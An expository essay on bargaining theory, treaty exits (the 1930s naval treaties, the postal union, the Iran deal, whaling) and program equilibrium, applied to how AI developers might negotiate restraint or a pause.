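In Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), neither side knows whether the other is bound. A bound party, which the paper calls irrational or obstinate, always demands the same share, accepts any offer at least that large and rejects anything smaller. A flexible party can pose as one. Once the two have made incompatible demands, each can effectively only hold out or concede, which means accepting what the other's demand leaves over. Improving an offer slightly doesn't help, because it reveals that the party is flexible. Something close to Myerson's result then applies, and that party soon concedes. If both sides can make offers often, the outcome doesn't depend on the order or timing of the offers.

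In one example, two parties each demand 0.6 of a gain worth 1. Both discount the future at a rate of 0.1, so a deal loses roughly a tenth of its value with each unit of delay. Party 1 has a 0.1 chance of being really bound to its demand, and party 2 has a 0.01 chance. Both know these figures.

Start with how fast each party concedes. A flexible party 1 could take 0.4 now. Waiting costs it interest on that amount, 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 per unit of time. If party 2 gives in instead, party 1 gets 0.6, a gain of 0.2. Party 1 is willing to keep waiting, and equally willing to stop, only if party 2 concedes at a rate of 0.04/0.2 = 0.2. In general, with discount rates r and demands α, party 2's rate is

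λ₂ = r₁(1 − α₂)/(α₁ + α₂ − 1),

and party 1's is the same with the subscripts exchanged. Here both are 0.2. If the rate were higher, party 1 would never concede, and if it were lower, party 1 would concede at once.

Only flexible parties concede, so the longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be bound. Party i's reputation at time t is the probability that it is bound, given that it has not yet conceded. This equals zᵢ/(1 − Fᵢ(t)), where zᵢ is the initial probability that it is bound and Fᵢ(t) is the probability that it has conceded by time t. If the concession rate is constant, reputation grows exponentially. At a rate of 0.2, party 1's reputation rises from 0.1 to about 0.27 after 5 units of time and 0.74 after 10, and reaches 1 at −ln(0.1)/0.2, or about 11.5. Party 2, starting at 0.01, would need about 23 units at the same rate.

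But the two reputations have to reach certainty at the same time. Suppose party 2 became certain at time 11.5 that party 1 was bound, while party 1 was still unsure about party 2. If party 2 was flexible, it would concede then. Party 1 would anticipate this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, which would leave party 2 no reason to wait during that time. Party 2 must therefore concede at time zero with some probability, so that holding out raises its reputation at the start. Its reputation has to grow tenfold over the contest, so it must begin at 0.1 instead of 0.01, and this requires party 2 to concede at time zero with probability 0.9.

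So party 2 gives in at once 90% of the time, even though there is a 90% chance that party 1 is bluffing. A flexible party 1 expects a payoff of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and a flexible party 2 expects 0.4. In the other 10% of cases both hold out, and the contest ends by about time 11.5 unless both are bound. There is a one in a thousand chance that both are bound, in which case they never reach a deal.

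Demanding too much weakens a bluff. If party 1 demanded 0.7 and party 2 found that just as believable, party 1's expected payoff would rise to about 0.64. At 0.8, it would fall to 0.4. Party 2 would then gain only 0.2 by conceding, so it would lose little by waiting, and party 1's reputation would grow so slowly that both parties would need 46 units of time to reach certainty. Party 2 would no longer have a reason to concede at the start.

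As both parties' chances of being bound shrink towards zero in proportion, the party whose reputation grows faster almost always wins at once, even if the other began with a small advantage. If each party can pose as any of many different types, their shares depend only on their patience. Party 1 gets r₂/(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the parties' discount rates. Two equally patient parties split the gain evenly, and a party that discounts at half its opponent's rate gets two thirds.

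Shinsuke Kambe developed a gentler version in 1999, which Fanning and Wolitzky also describe. Neither party is bound at the outset, but each may become bound to its demand after making it. The parties then choose compatible demands that would make the contest a tie. If party 1 has a 0.1 chance of becoming bound, party 2 has a 0.01 chance, and both are equally patient, they agree immediately and party 1 gets two thirds.

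### How far to trust the contest

The worked case requires both parties to agree on how likely each is to be bound. Two AI companies don't agree on this, and a sworn statement by a rival's chief executive hardly supplies a figure. Fanning and Wolitzky concede that real bargainers may have no precise sense of this probability, and they report a result of Wolitzky's that requires less knowledge. If a party announces a path of demands and then becomes bound to it with probability z, it can secure 1/(1 − ln z) against a flexible opponent, without assuming that the opponent predicts its behaviour correctly. That is about 0.30 when z is 0.1 and 0.18 when z is 0.01, well below the 0.58 above. To get it, the party must ask for compensation for any delay, so its demand rises over time.

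Another of Wolitzky's results concerns a party that claims to be bound, behaves as if it were for a long time, and then accepts any offer. If such parties are more common than truly bound ones, an opponent does better to wait. In that case, a year of firmness is poor evidence that the party will hold firm for a second year.

A party may also hold out because it is waiting for news. Fanning studied bargainers whose costs of delay might change on a known date, such as an election. They make incompatible demands and wait to see whose costs go up, even though some compromises would benefit both. Proposing a compromise doesn't help, because it makes waiting more attractive to the other side, which can then hope for either good news or the compromise. A developer expecting the results of a large training run could be holding out for this reason and look just as stubborn as one that can't change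 course.

A mediator can sometimes help tell a binding commitment from a bluff. In Fanning's model, the mediator asks each side in private whether it would accept a deal and announces the deal only if both say yes. For this to work, the mediator must sometimes stay silent even when both have agreed. Otherwise a flexible party that had said yes would know from the silence that its opponent had refused, and saying yes in private would be less safe. The method helps if the parties dislike risk, or if their demands are larger than the probability of being bound, as in the worked case.

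### Outside options and threats to leave

In Abreu and Gul's model, neither party has an outside option, so a party that becomes sure its opponent is bound can do no better than concede. *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* (Compte and Jehiel, 2002) adds one. Suppose that in the worked case either party could leave at any time and get 0.45. Two flexible parties wouldn't leave, because an even split is better, but leaving is better than conceding, which brings only 0.4. If a flexible party convinces its opponent that it can't back down, the opponent therefore leaves instead of conceding. Bluffing no longer helps, and in the only equilibrium each flexible party shows that it is flexible as soon as it can. Compte and Jehiel reach a similar conclusion when only one party has the option, or when it becomes available later.

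This works only against large demands. A bluffer that asked for 0.52 would leave its opponent 0.48, which is more than 0.45, so the opponent would rather concede than walk away. Fanning and Wolitzky therefore think the result matters most when the possible bound types are few and aggressive. A developer can still limit how much it loses to a rival's bluff by improving what it gets without a deal, even if it never uses that alternative.

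A party can also threaten to leave. Ozyurt (2015), in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, distinguishes the claim "I will concede nothing more" from the claim "I will go if you refuse". When one party can credibly make the second claim and so set a deadline, the model has a single, efficient outcome, and bargaining power shifts to the party that can influence the deadline. Kambe (2025), in *The prevalence of take-it-or-leave-it offers*, gets a similar effect without any obstinate types. Each round of bargaining has a fixed cost, and a party whose offer has just failed expects little from the next round, where the other side makes the offer. That party would rather leave, and the other side accepts the offer because it knows this.

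Sometimes an outsider can check the claim. *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2025) models a dispute in which one party can threaten to go to a court or an arbitrator who will discover whether its demand is justified. Bluffers make this threat too. But a party that could call in the arbitrator and doesn't gives its opponent a reason to doubt it, so having the option can hurt that party. If its demand is unjustified, it benefits from the option only when its initial reputation is neither very low nor very high. A company that says its contracts forbid a pause is in roughly this position, because it could show them to an auditor. If it keeps declining to, that should count against its claim, although it may have commercial reasons for secrecy.

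### When the stubborn party chooses its demand

In Abreu and Gul's model, a bound party has a fixed demand and no choices to make. In Sanktjohanser's model, each party knows before the talks whether it will be able to concede later, and a party that won't be able to concede chooses its demand with that in mind. May's red lines fit Sanktjohanser's model better.

The other side therefore learns much less from a tough demand. In one of Sanktjohanser's examples, each party has a 10 per cent chance of being stubborn, and flexible and stubborn parties both choose at random between demanding a third and demanding four fifths. Flexible parties demand four fifths 62 per cent of the time and stubborn ones 77 per cent, so hearing that demand should raise the estimate that the speaker is stubborn from 10 per cent to only about 12. The two kinds can expect payoffs of around 0.37 and 0.36, less than the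 0.5 they would have got from an even split.

A modest demand can even be the sign of a party that can't back down. If half of all parties are stubborn, there is an equilibrium in which every stubborn party asks for a third and every flexible one asks for four fifths. A stubborn party has more to lose from a clash, because if its opponent is stubborn too, it will never get anything. A flexible party can ask for a lot and back down later. In this equilibrium, long delays occur only between two flexible parties.

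These are only some of the possible outcomes. Sanktjohanser's main result is that when stubborn parties are rare, any payoff from zero up to an even split can arise in a symmetric equilibrium. That result depends on parties being certain that anyone who makes an unexpected high demand is flexible. If every unexpected demand might have come from a stubborn party, the only symmetric equilibrium in which stubborn and flexible parties make the same demands is an immediate even split. Still, the contrast with Abreu and Gul is a good reason not to infer commitment from the size of a demand.

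### Bluffing in the laboratory

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, ran Abreu and Gul's contest in a laboratory. Two bargainers named their demands simultaneously, and if the demands clashed, each could hold out or give in. In some treatments, subjects could not tell whether their opponent was a person or a computer that never moved from a fixed demand. Subjects made the computer's demand more often in these treatments than in a control treatment where every opponent was human, so they understood the value of being mistaken for the computer. But many still asked for an even split, and standoffs lasted longer than the theory predicts.

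*The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) reports an experiment in which subjects took turns making offers over a pie that shrank by 10 per cent each round. Some opponents were robots that insisted on 70 per cent. In two of the four main treatments, a subject could walk away with a third of the pie, slightly more than the 30 per cent they would get by accepting a robot's demand. Compte and Jehiel's argument implies that nobody should then copy the robots, and the option did sharply reduce both imitation and delay. Without robots in the pool, it had no effect on imitation, perhaps because subjects no longer shared an idea of what a committed opponent would demand.

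But the bargainers gained nothing overall, because they left too often, which cancelled the benefit of quicker agreements. They left partly because some preferred a smaller payoff to an unfair deal. Heggedal and colleagues also found that some people kept making aggressive demands after plenty of experience, even though they had no robot to imitate.

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) studied commitment when there was no doubt about who was bound. In each of 16 rounds, 288 students were paired with new partners to divide 12 euros. The proposer offered a division, and the responder stated the least they would accept. If the two failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one treatment, neither player could make a commitment beforehand. In another, the responder could first bind themselves, visibly and irrevocably, to refuse anything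 below a chosen amount. In a third, both players could bind themselves at the same time.

A self-interested responder who can commit should insist on 10 euros, leaving the proposer the 2 it would get anyway. Responders bound themselves to about 6.4 euros on average. Proposers in the ordinary game had the equivalent advantage and exploited it far more. Commitment still earned responders an average of 1.24 euros more per round. By the last round, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary game when only the responder could commit, and 26 points more likely when both could. When both could commit, nearly everyone ended up bound to 5 or 6 euros.

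People who could have bound themselves into deadlock mostly used the commitment device to settle on an even split. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain this best. The experiment isn't a fair test of the 2008 deadlock model, because commitments never failed and the proposer had little to gain by making one. Participants were also dividing a clear sum with an obvious fair split. Developers have no such focal point when they argue about what counts as an equal pause and one has more chips while the other has better models.

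### A party with no demand to meet

The obstinate party in these models and experiments stops once it gets its share, which makes it easy to deal with in one respect. Some pre-committed parties are similar, such as a holdout that will join for a larger allocation of computing capacity, or a member that threatens to leave unless the terms improve. But no offer will keep a party that is bound to leave whatever happens. If A gives it 60 per cent of the gains from an agreement, it will take them if it can, and still leave.

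In Abreu and Gul's contest, each refusal makes it more likely that B is bound to its demand, which gives A more reason to concede. But if B may be bound to leave, each refusal gives A less reason to concede, because the concession is more likely to be wasted. A negotiator who keeps improving the offer because B looks determined may therefore make the largest concessions when B is least likely to accept them.

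The prisoner's dilemma payoffs show how much it is worth to A to know in advance whether B will keep a deal. Suppose B says it will return to restraint for a side payment of 1, but A thinks there is a probability p that B will race regardless. If A pays in advance, it gets 3 − 1 = 2 when B returns and 1 − 1 = 0 when B races anyway. Without a deal it gets 1, so paying in advance makes sense only if p is below one half. If A could find out first, it would pay only if B was going to return, and would expect 2 − p. At p = ½ that is 1.5 instead of 1, so A should be willing to spend up to half the side payment to find out. At p = 0.1 the knowledge is worth only 0.1.

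Paying only after B has visibly stopped gives A the same protection without losing anything. But A usually has other things at stake before then. If A holds back during the talks, as in the stalling example, it loses 1 each round, so finding out whether B is bluffing after two rounds instead of ten avoids a loss of 8.

A can test B by offering exactly what B has asked for, to be delivered once B does its part. By definition, an obstinate party accepts an offer that meets its demand. A party that turns down its own terms, or replaces them whenever someone is about to meet them, was probably never going to stay. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to have a genuine demand or to be bound to leave. If a party with a genuine demand would accept such an offer 90 per cent of the time, and a party bound to leave would accept it 5 per cent of the time, a single refusal raises the probability that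 B is bound to leave from 50 to about 90 per cent.

By using the test, A gives up whatever it might have won by bargaining. In the worked contest, a flexible party 1 that met its opponent's demand would get 0.4 instead of 0.58. A bluffer may also respond to an easy offer by asking for more, which looks much like the behaviour of a party that intends to leave. So the test suits cases where B's stated demand is close to something A would accept anyway, or where A already strongly suspects that no offer would satisfy B. It doesn't detect a party that means to sign and cheat in secret, which is one reason to ask for a deposit along with a signature.

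A good alternative to the deal protects A and also helps it test whether B is really bound. If B can see that A would make a pact with others rather than meet an extreme demand, a flexible B gains nothing by pretending to be bound and should stop early, as in Compte and Jehiel's model. If B still refuses, it is more likely to be unable to accept. This inference is weaker with real people, because some participants in Heggedal and colleagues' experiment walked away from offers because they thought them unfair.

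## Compromise proposals to states that had announced an exit

Treaties provide real examples of bargaining with a party that has already decided to leave. Helfer (2005) found in *Exiting Treaties* that the most common exit clause lets a state leave only after giving notice. Until the notice takes effect, the other members know the state has decided to leave and can still offer it different terms.

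A state that has announced its exit may accept a compromise and stay, or it may take the concession and leave anyway. Either way, the compromise may weaken the agreement for everyone, because members often can't relax a rule for one state without relaxing it for all. In most of the cases below, talks broke down before there was a compromise to accept.

Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to each loyal member if the leaver stays and 7 if it goes, and that looser terms reduce either value by 2. If the loyal members loosen the terms straight away, they each get 8 if the leaver stays and 5 if it goes. This is better than keeping the old terms and letting it go only if the chance that it stays is above two in three. If the looser terms take effect only when the leaver withdraws its notice, they each get 8 if it stays and 7 if it goes, so the offer itself can't leave them worse off. But other members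 may then give notice to win concessions of their own. A second concession of the same size would leave each loyal member with 6, less than if they had let the first leaver go.

A concession that fails to win over the state it was meant for may still be worth making, because it can bring in others. In 1994 governments rewrote the seabed mining rules in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, largely to meet American objections. The United States signed the new rules but has never ratified them. Germany and Britain, which had shared some of its objections, joined the convention.

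### How much an agreement asks and how many join

How much members give up by loosening an agreement depends on its depth of cooperation, which Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) define in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. An AI company's pledge to keep publishing safety reports has almost no depth, while a promise to hold back a finished model has a lot.

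Some scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues objected that states choose which treaties to sign, and tend to choose ones they can easily keep. SALT II, for example, a 1979 arms control treaty, allowed the American and Soviet arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Governments reached consensus on an anti-pollution plan for the Mediterranean by removing every meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution kept rising.

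In a worked example by Downs and colleagues, two states would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent if they had no treaty. If one cheats, the other ends the treaty for a number of periods. With an interest rate of 5 per cent, two periods of punishment are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. Even a threat to end the treaty forever can protect a cut of only about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty as the cuts deepen. A deep agreement therefore needs either strong enforcement or members with little reason to defect. Downs and colleagues suggest that some treaties might do better to admit only states that will seldom need to defect, but they say they do not know whether governments have to choose between a deep treaty and one with many members.

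In a later model by the same three researchers, states do have to choose between wide membership and a strict rule. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains the model with an example of eleven states. Left alone, they would emit 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 110 units of pollution, and those that join vote on one ceiling for all members. If every state joins, the middle member emits 60 units, so the ceiling is 60. If only the five cleanest join, it is 30. The small group has the stricter rule but cuts emissions by only 30 units, while the large group cuts them by 150, assuming that no state below the ceiling pollutes more.

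Gilligan has two objections. First, states that lose a vote can refuse to sign, so the most polluting states might never accept a ceiling of 60. Second, treaties can set different levels for different states. The Kyoto Protocol set greenhouse gas limits that varied among industrialised countries and set none for developing countries. When members can have different limits in Gilligan's model, admitting a reluctant state no longer loosens the limits on the others, so the trade-off disappears.

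The evidence on actual treaties is mixed. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, examined more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer states ratified treaties with specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement clauses made no significant difference, and offers of assistance attracted members. Two of the same researchers, Spilker and Koubi, studied 162 countries and 220 environmental agreements and found that legally "hard" treaties deterred states from ratifying. Such studies can cover only treaties that exist, and Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardest problems may never lead to one.

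Bargaining with a state that is leaving a treaty also differs from bargaining over a new one. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups face a trade-off between breadth and depth in their initial trade agreements because their members' preferences vary so much, but that this trade-off should be absent from follow-up agreements. That is encouraging for members who want to revise a treaty, but less so when one of them has just given notice and shown how far its preferences are from the others'.

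If Gilligan is right, members trying to keep a departing state should first look for a concession that applies to that state alone, such as a separate limit, a later deadline or a side payment, because they give up more by lowering the standard for everybody.

### Japan and the naval treaties, 1934–1938

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave the United States, Britain and Japan battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. By 1934 Japan wanted to replace the ratio with a "common upper limit", a single ceiling for all the main navies. Gilligan's remedy of separate limits would not have helped, because Japan objected to having separate limits.

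Britain looked for a compromise that would satisfy Japanese pride without changing the balance of fleets. In November 1934, according to State Department records, its foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, planned to ask whether Japan would accept a treaty that acknowledged equal sovereign rights in its preamble but kept maximum building programmes at existing levels. According to another State Department record, the Japanese ambassador in London, Tsuneo Matsudaira, doubted that his government could accept building programmes fixed by contract.

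Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, and Hull (1934), the American secretary of state, acknowledged it the same day in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*. One power's notice ended the treaty for all of them at the end of 1936. In the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito wrote that Japan had wanted all the powers to give notice jointly and still hoped for a new agreement. A government only playing for time could have written the same, but Japan did have a definite proposal.

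Japan proposed a common ceiling on fleet size at a conference in London that opened in December 1935. It said it hoped the ceiling would be low enough to require substantial cuts in its own fleet, and it would allow small adjustments for countries with greater needs. The American delegation instead offered proportional cuts to all fleets. Its chairman, Norman Davis, objected to parity in a statement of 15 January 1936 (Davis, in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*). He argued that a country's security also depends on its distance from other powers, its coastline and its outlying possessions, so equal fleets would give a naturally well-defended country far more than it needed for defence. Japan withdrew from the conference the same day.

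Probably no deal on relative fleet size could have satisfied both sides. The Japanese government regarded the existing ratio as inadmissible, and Davis thought parity would make the United States less secure than that ratio did. The United States and Britain also had little fear of failing to reach a deal. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, their leaders were convinced they could win an arms race against Japan.

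The remaining powers kept negotiating, and on 25 March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a treaty that limited battleships to 35,000 tons each and their guns to 14 inches, according to the encyclopedia entry *London Naval Treaties*. It put no limit on total tonnage. Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, told a Senate committee that the new treaty was less rigid and less far-reaching than the old ones, and hoped that this would help it last. The treaty dropped the ratio that Japan had objected to, but Japan still did not sign. Japan was not the only reason for the change, since every power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to renew the old limits and ratios.

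Even the 14-inch gun limit depended on Japan because, much like a minimum participation clause, it would hold only if the other main naval powers adopted it too. Britain's ambassador in Tokyo prepared to ask for Japan's agreement and to warn against shipbuilding that would make others exceed the limits and, in the words of a State Department record, "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground". Japan declined the gun limit on 27 March 1937, according to Hansard (1937), the record of British parliamentary debates. The maximum then became 16 inches.

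The warning referred to Article 25, the "escalator clause". If a state outside the treaty built ships that exceeded the treaty's limits, the clause allowed a signatory to exceed them too, after consulting the other signatories about how far to go. This protected signatories from a holdout without requiring them to abandon the whole treaty, but to use the clause they needed to know what the holdout was building.

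On 12 February 1938, Japan refused an American request for its naval building plans. It argued in its reply, reproduced in a chronology on ibiblio, that exchanging information would not bring fair disarmament while there was no limit on the total size of fleets. In drafting their case for using the clause that allowed departures from the treaty, American officials wrote that Japan's silence left no alternative but to accept reports of oversized battleships, according to a State Department telegram. A French diplomat, however, said in a statement also in State Department records that his government had been unable to confirm the reports, and warned of what a first departure from the treaty would mean for the states that kept to it.

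Britain and the United States invoked the clause in notes that were public by 1 April, according to a press report in the collection of the National Library of New Zealand. France said it would keep to 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit, according to *Navy Strength*, another newspaper report, in Papers Past. After three months of talks, the three powers signed a protocol on 30 June 1938 that raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Hansard (1938) records that the British government had wanted a lower limit, but that the powers could not agree on one, and that Britain would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being. Britain signed a similar protocol with Germany the same day.

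Reports about one holdout thus led to a ceiling nearly 29 per cent higher for states that had not objected to the old one. The reports were correct. Japan had laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, and Downs and colleagues give its weight as 95 per cent above the announced figure. They list the ship among breaches of the Washington Treaty, but that treaty had expired ten months before the keel was laid, and Japan was by then a holdout with no obligations to the others.

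Japan had been secretly breaking the treaty before it gave notice. Its cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent heavier than announced, and Downs and colleagues cite research finding that the United States missed most of the Japanese violations. The United States also broke the treaty, with two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. Within a few years, Japan broke the agreement, gave lawful notice and became a holdout. The escalator clause covered only the last of these. A compromise on the ratio might have kept Japan in the treaty, but the other parties would still have needed a way to detect violations.

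### The United States and the postal union, 2018–2019

The Universal Postal Union sets what national postal services pay each other for delivering foreign mail. Under its rates, sending a small packet from China to an American address could cost less than sending it from one American city to another. On 17 October 2018, the United States gave a year's notice of withdrawal. It wanted to set its own charges for incoming packets, and said from the beginning that it would cancel the notice if negotiations succeeded.

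At an extraordinary congress in Geneva in September 2019, the members voted down a proposal to let every country set its own charges at once, then agreed without opposition on a slower change. Countries that received more than 75,000 tonnes of letters and small packets a year could set their own charges from July 2020, while others could phase them in from 2021 to 2025. The United States agreed to pay the union about $40 million over five years. In October it withdrew its exit notice, days before it would have left.

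This is the only one of the four cases in which the party stayed. The compromise gave different members different timetables, much as Gilligan would advise, and the side payment went from the United States to the organisation it had threatened to leave. The compromise still changed the rules for every member, and countries whose exporters had relied on cheap delivery lost some of that advantage so that the United States would stay.

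### The Iran nuclear deal, 2018

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. On 12 January 2018 President Trump extended that relief but said he would not do so again unless European governments helped fix what he saw as the deal's flaws. He wanted immediate inspections at any site Iran was asked to open, permanent limits on enrichment, and action against long-range missiles. The next deadline for extending the relief was 12 May.

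British, French and German officials negotiated a supplementary text with the US State Department. They made progress on inspections and missiles, and the three governments proposed new European sanctions over Iran's missile programme. The expiry dates were much harder because the Europeans could not remove them without Iran's consent, and Iran was not in the talks. President Macron took a proposal for a wider agreement to Washington in late April, but on 8 May Trump announced that the United States was leaving.

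It is hard to say whether a finished text would have changed Trump's mind. He had campaigned against the Iran nuclear deal, so keeping it would have hurt him politically. John Bolton, who became his national security adviser in April 2018, had published a plan for leaving the deal the summer before. The American officials in the talks may have been sincere and still unable to secure the president's agreement.

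The deal had no exit clause for the United States to invoke. American officials had described it as a set of political commitments and not a treaty, whereas Iran called the return of sanctions a violation. The other parties stayed in. The European Union barred its companies from complying with the renewed American sanctions, but many large firms left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the American market. Iran kept to the main nuclear limits for about a year after the American exit and began exceeding them in July 2019. The deal was still formally in force, but Iran had lost much of what it had been promised in return for restraint.

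### Japan and the whaling commission, 2018–2019

Japan itself proposed a compromise before it left the International Whaling Commission. The commission had voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, and Japan had gone on hunting under permits for scientific research. In September 2018, at a meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil, Japan proposed reforms that included a committee on sustainable whaling, a route to catch limits for abundant species and an easier voting rule for changing the commission's regulations. Members rejected the package by 41 votes to 27, with two abstentions.

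Japan had not yet given notice, though it warned after the vote that it might have to reconsider its membership. It announced its withdrawal on 26 December, left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. In 2010 the commission's chairman had proposed a compromise that would have allowed ten years of limited commercial hunting under international supervision, with total catches below their existing level, but the members could not agree on that either.

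The majority in the International Whaling Commission kept its ban on commercial whaling but lost Japan as a member. This may not have been a bad result for the ban's supporters, at least in terms of the number of whales killed. Japan's research programmes had allowed for about 640 whales a year, over half of them in the Antarctic. After leaving, Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic and set its commercial quota for 2020 at 383. However, the remaining members no longer had any say over that quota, so Japan was free to raise it.

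Helfer describes how Iceland left the same commission earlier, in 1992, helped other whaling states found a rival organisation, and rejoined ten years later. A state that refuses a compromise or leaves may therefore reverse its decision later.

### Why the postal compromise worked

The United States had named its terms for staying in the postal union, and the members at the congress could grant them. In the Iran talks, the Europeans could not grant the most important demand. Japan's terms were clear in both of its cases, but the other naval powers thought parity would endanger them, and most members of the whaling commission did not want commercial whaling on any terms.

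Leaving would also have been a nuisance for the United States, which would have had to quickly arrange mail delivery with postal services around the world. Withdrawing the notice had almost no downside, because the administration could present the new charges as a victory. The president could not reverse course as easily on the nuclear deal, because he had called it a disaster.

By the definition used here, the United States was never a pre-committed party in the postal case. It preferred leaving to accepting the existing terms, but it could change its mind without losing much. The case is good evidence that a state may give notice of exit to seek better terms, but it offers little support for the idea that a compromise can retain a party that would lose a lot by reversing its decision.

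In another of Helfer's examples, the United States gave notice to leave the Warsaw Convention, which governs airlines' liability to their passengers, to force a change in the rules. The United States achieved its aims and withdrew the notice before it took effect.

The four cases can't show which of these differences mattered, since the postal case differs from the rest in several ways at once. They also involve only two leavers, Japan and the United States, both powerful enough for others to want to keep them. A small state that gives notice may get no offer. Nor are the four a random sample, because historians and journalists write much more about dramatic exits than about quiet settlements. Even if they were, one success in four would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 80 per cent.

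### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or roughly one exit for every 21 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded in that period, or 3.5 per cent, had lost a member, so exits are concentrated in a small number of treaties. Older treaties have more exits; states have left 14 per cent of those concluded in the first five years after the Second World War.

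Exit looks even rarer in a later count. For 1945 to 2010, the United Nations Treaty Series contains 74,255 instruments of ratification and 572 unilateral exits, or one exit for every 130 ratifications. The counts probably differ partly because they define exit differently. Helfer's total includes routine departures that would not call for a compromise offer, such as when a state automatically leaves an old labour convention by joining its replacement.

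Neither count measures how often compromises succeed. Helfer leaves out exit notices that states withdrew before they took effect, so the American notices to the postal union and under the Warsaw Convention would not appear in data collected this way. Threats to leave that never became formal notices are missing too. Anyone who judges compromise by completed exits will therefore underestimate how often it works, because the data include failed offers but omit those that persuaded a state to stay.

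The figures also don't cover secret breaches. Helfer criticises political scientists for treating leaving and cheating as the same kind of defection. A state that leaves openly gives up its vote and its influence over other members, while one that cheats keeps both. Helfer warns that if leaving becomes too difficult, states may refuse to join, or may stay in and break the rules when compliance becomes burdensome.

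Losing a member is often less dangerous than the member's threats suggest. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* examines withdrawals from 1815 to 2014 and finds that one departure does not generally affect an organisation's chance of survival, though the risk rises with the share of members that leave. Many of the dominant regional powers that left came back, often after reforms. An organisation can therefore sometimes refuse a departing member's terms and negotiate its return later. The parties to the Washington Treaty did not have this option, because one party's notice of termination ended the treaty for all of them.

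Schmidt argues that withdrawing from a treaty damages a state's relations with the remaining members, which then ratify fewer agreements with it. The argument draws on data on treaties registered with the United Nations and a study of France's exit from a NATO agreement on the status of foreign forces. A government deciding whether to accept a compromise may easily overlook this damage because it affects future agreements.

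## Promises that depend on what others do

A developer that restrains itself whatever its rival does gives the rival a reason to race. A conditional commitment removes that reason. It is a promise to restrain oneself if, and only if, specified others do too. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma table A visibly binds itself to such a promise. B can no longer get 4 by racing while A holds back. B now gets 3 if it restrains itself and 1 if it races, and A gets the same as B in both cases, so A can no longer end up with 0.

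The promise changes what B gets from each of its options, so it has no effect on a B that has only one option left. As in the earlier bargain, a B that would lose more than 2 by revoking its decision still races unless A adds a side payment. In the prisoner's dilemma, A loses nothing by promising, because it still gets the 1 it would have got by racing anyway. In chicken, the promise can leave A worse off. If B is bound to race, A has promised to race too and gets 0, when it could have had 1 by giving way.

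Two conditional promises can also leave both developers waiting. If each promises to show restraint if the other does, both keep their word whether they both show restraint or both race. Game theorists have treated such promises as computer programs and worked out how they can refer to each other without getting stuck.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. The program reads the other player's program and then cooperates or defects. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither player could gain by switching to a different program. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues trace the simplest cooperative example to the 1980s and call it CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise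 defects. If both developers submit CliqueBot, each gets 3, and if one of them submitted anything else instead, that developer would get at most 1.

In 2010 Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved more generally that, with suitable conditional commitments, two players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma table, that means any feasible outcome worth at least 1 to each. These outcomes include mutual restraint, mutual racing, and a lopsided arrangement worth an average of 1.5 to A and 3.5 to B. Mutual racing is an equilibrium when both players use programs that always defect, because neither can get more than 1 against such a program.

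CliqueBot is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code is enough to make two copies defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could work out whether another was worth cooperating with, and studied FairBot. It cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

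DefectBot always defects, so FairBot cannot find a proof that DefectBot will cooperate, assuming FairBot's proof system never proves anything false. FairBot therefore defects, and each side gets a payoff of 1.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. They can't settle this by running each other's code, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end. Proof still works because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. Under the theorem, if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself.

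If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, each FairBot would find that the other provably cooperates, so each would cooperate, and the statement would be true. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate, and each gets 3. The two programs don't have to be identical, so FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate too.

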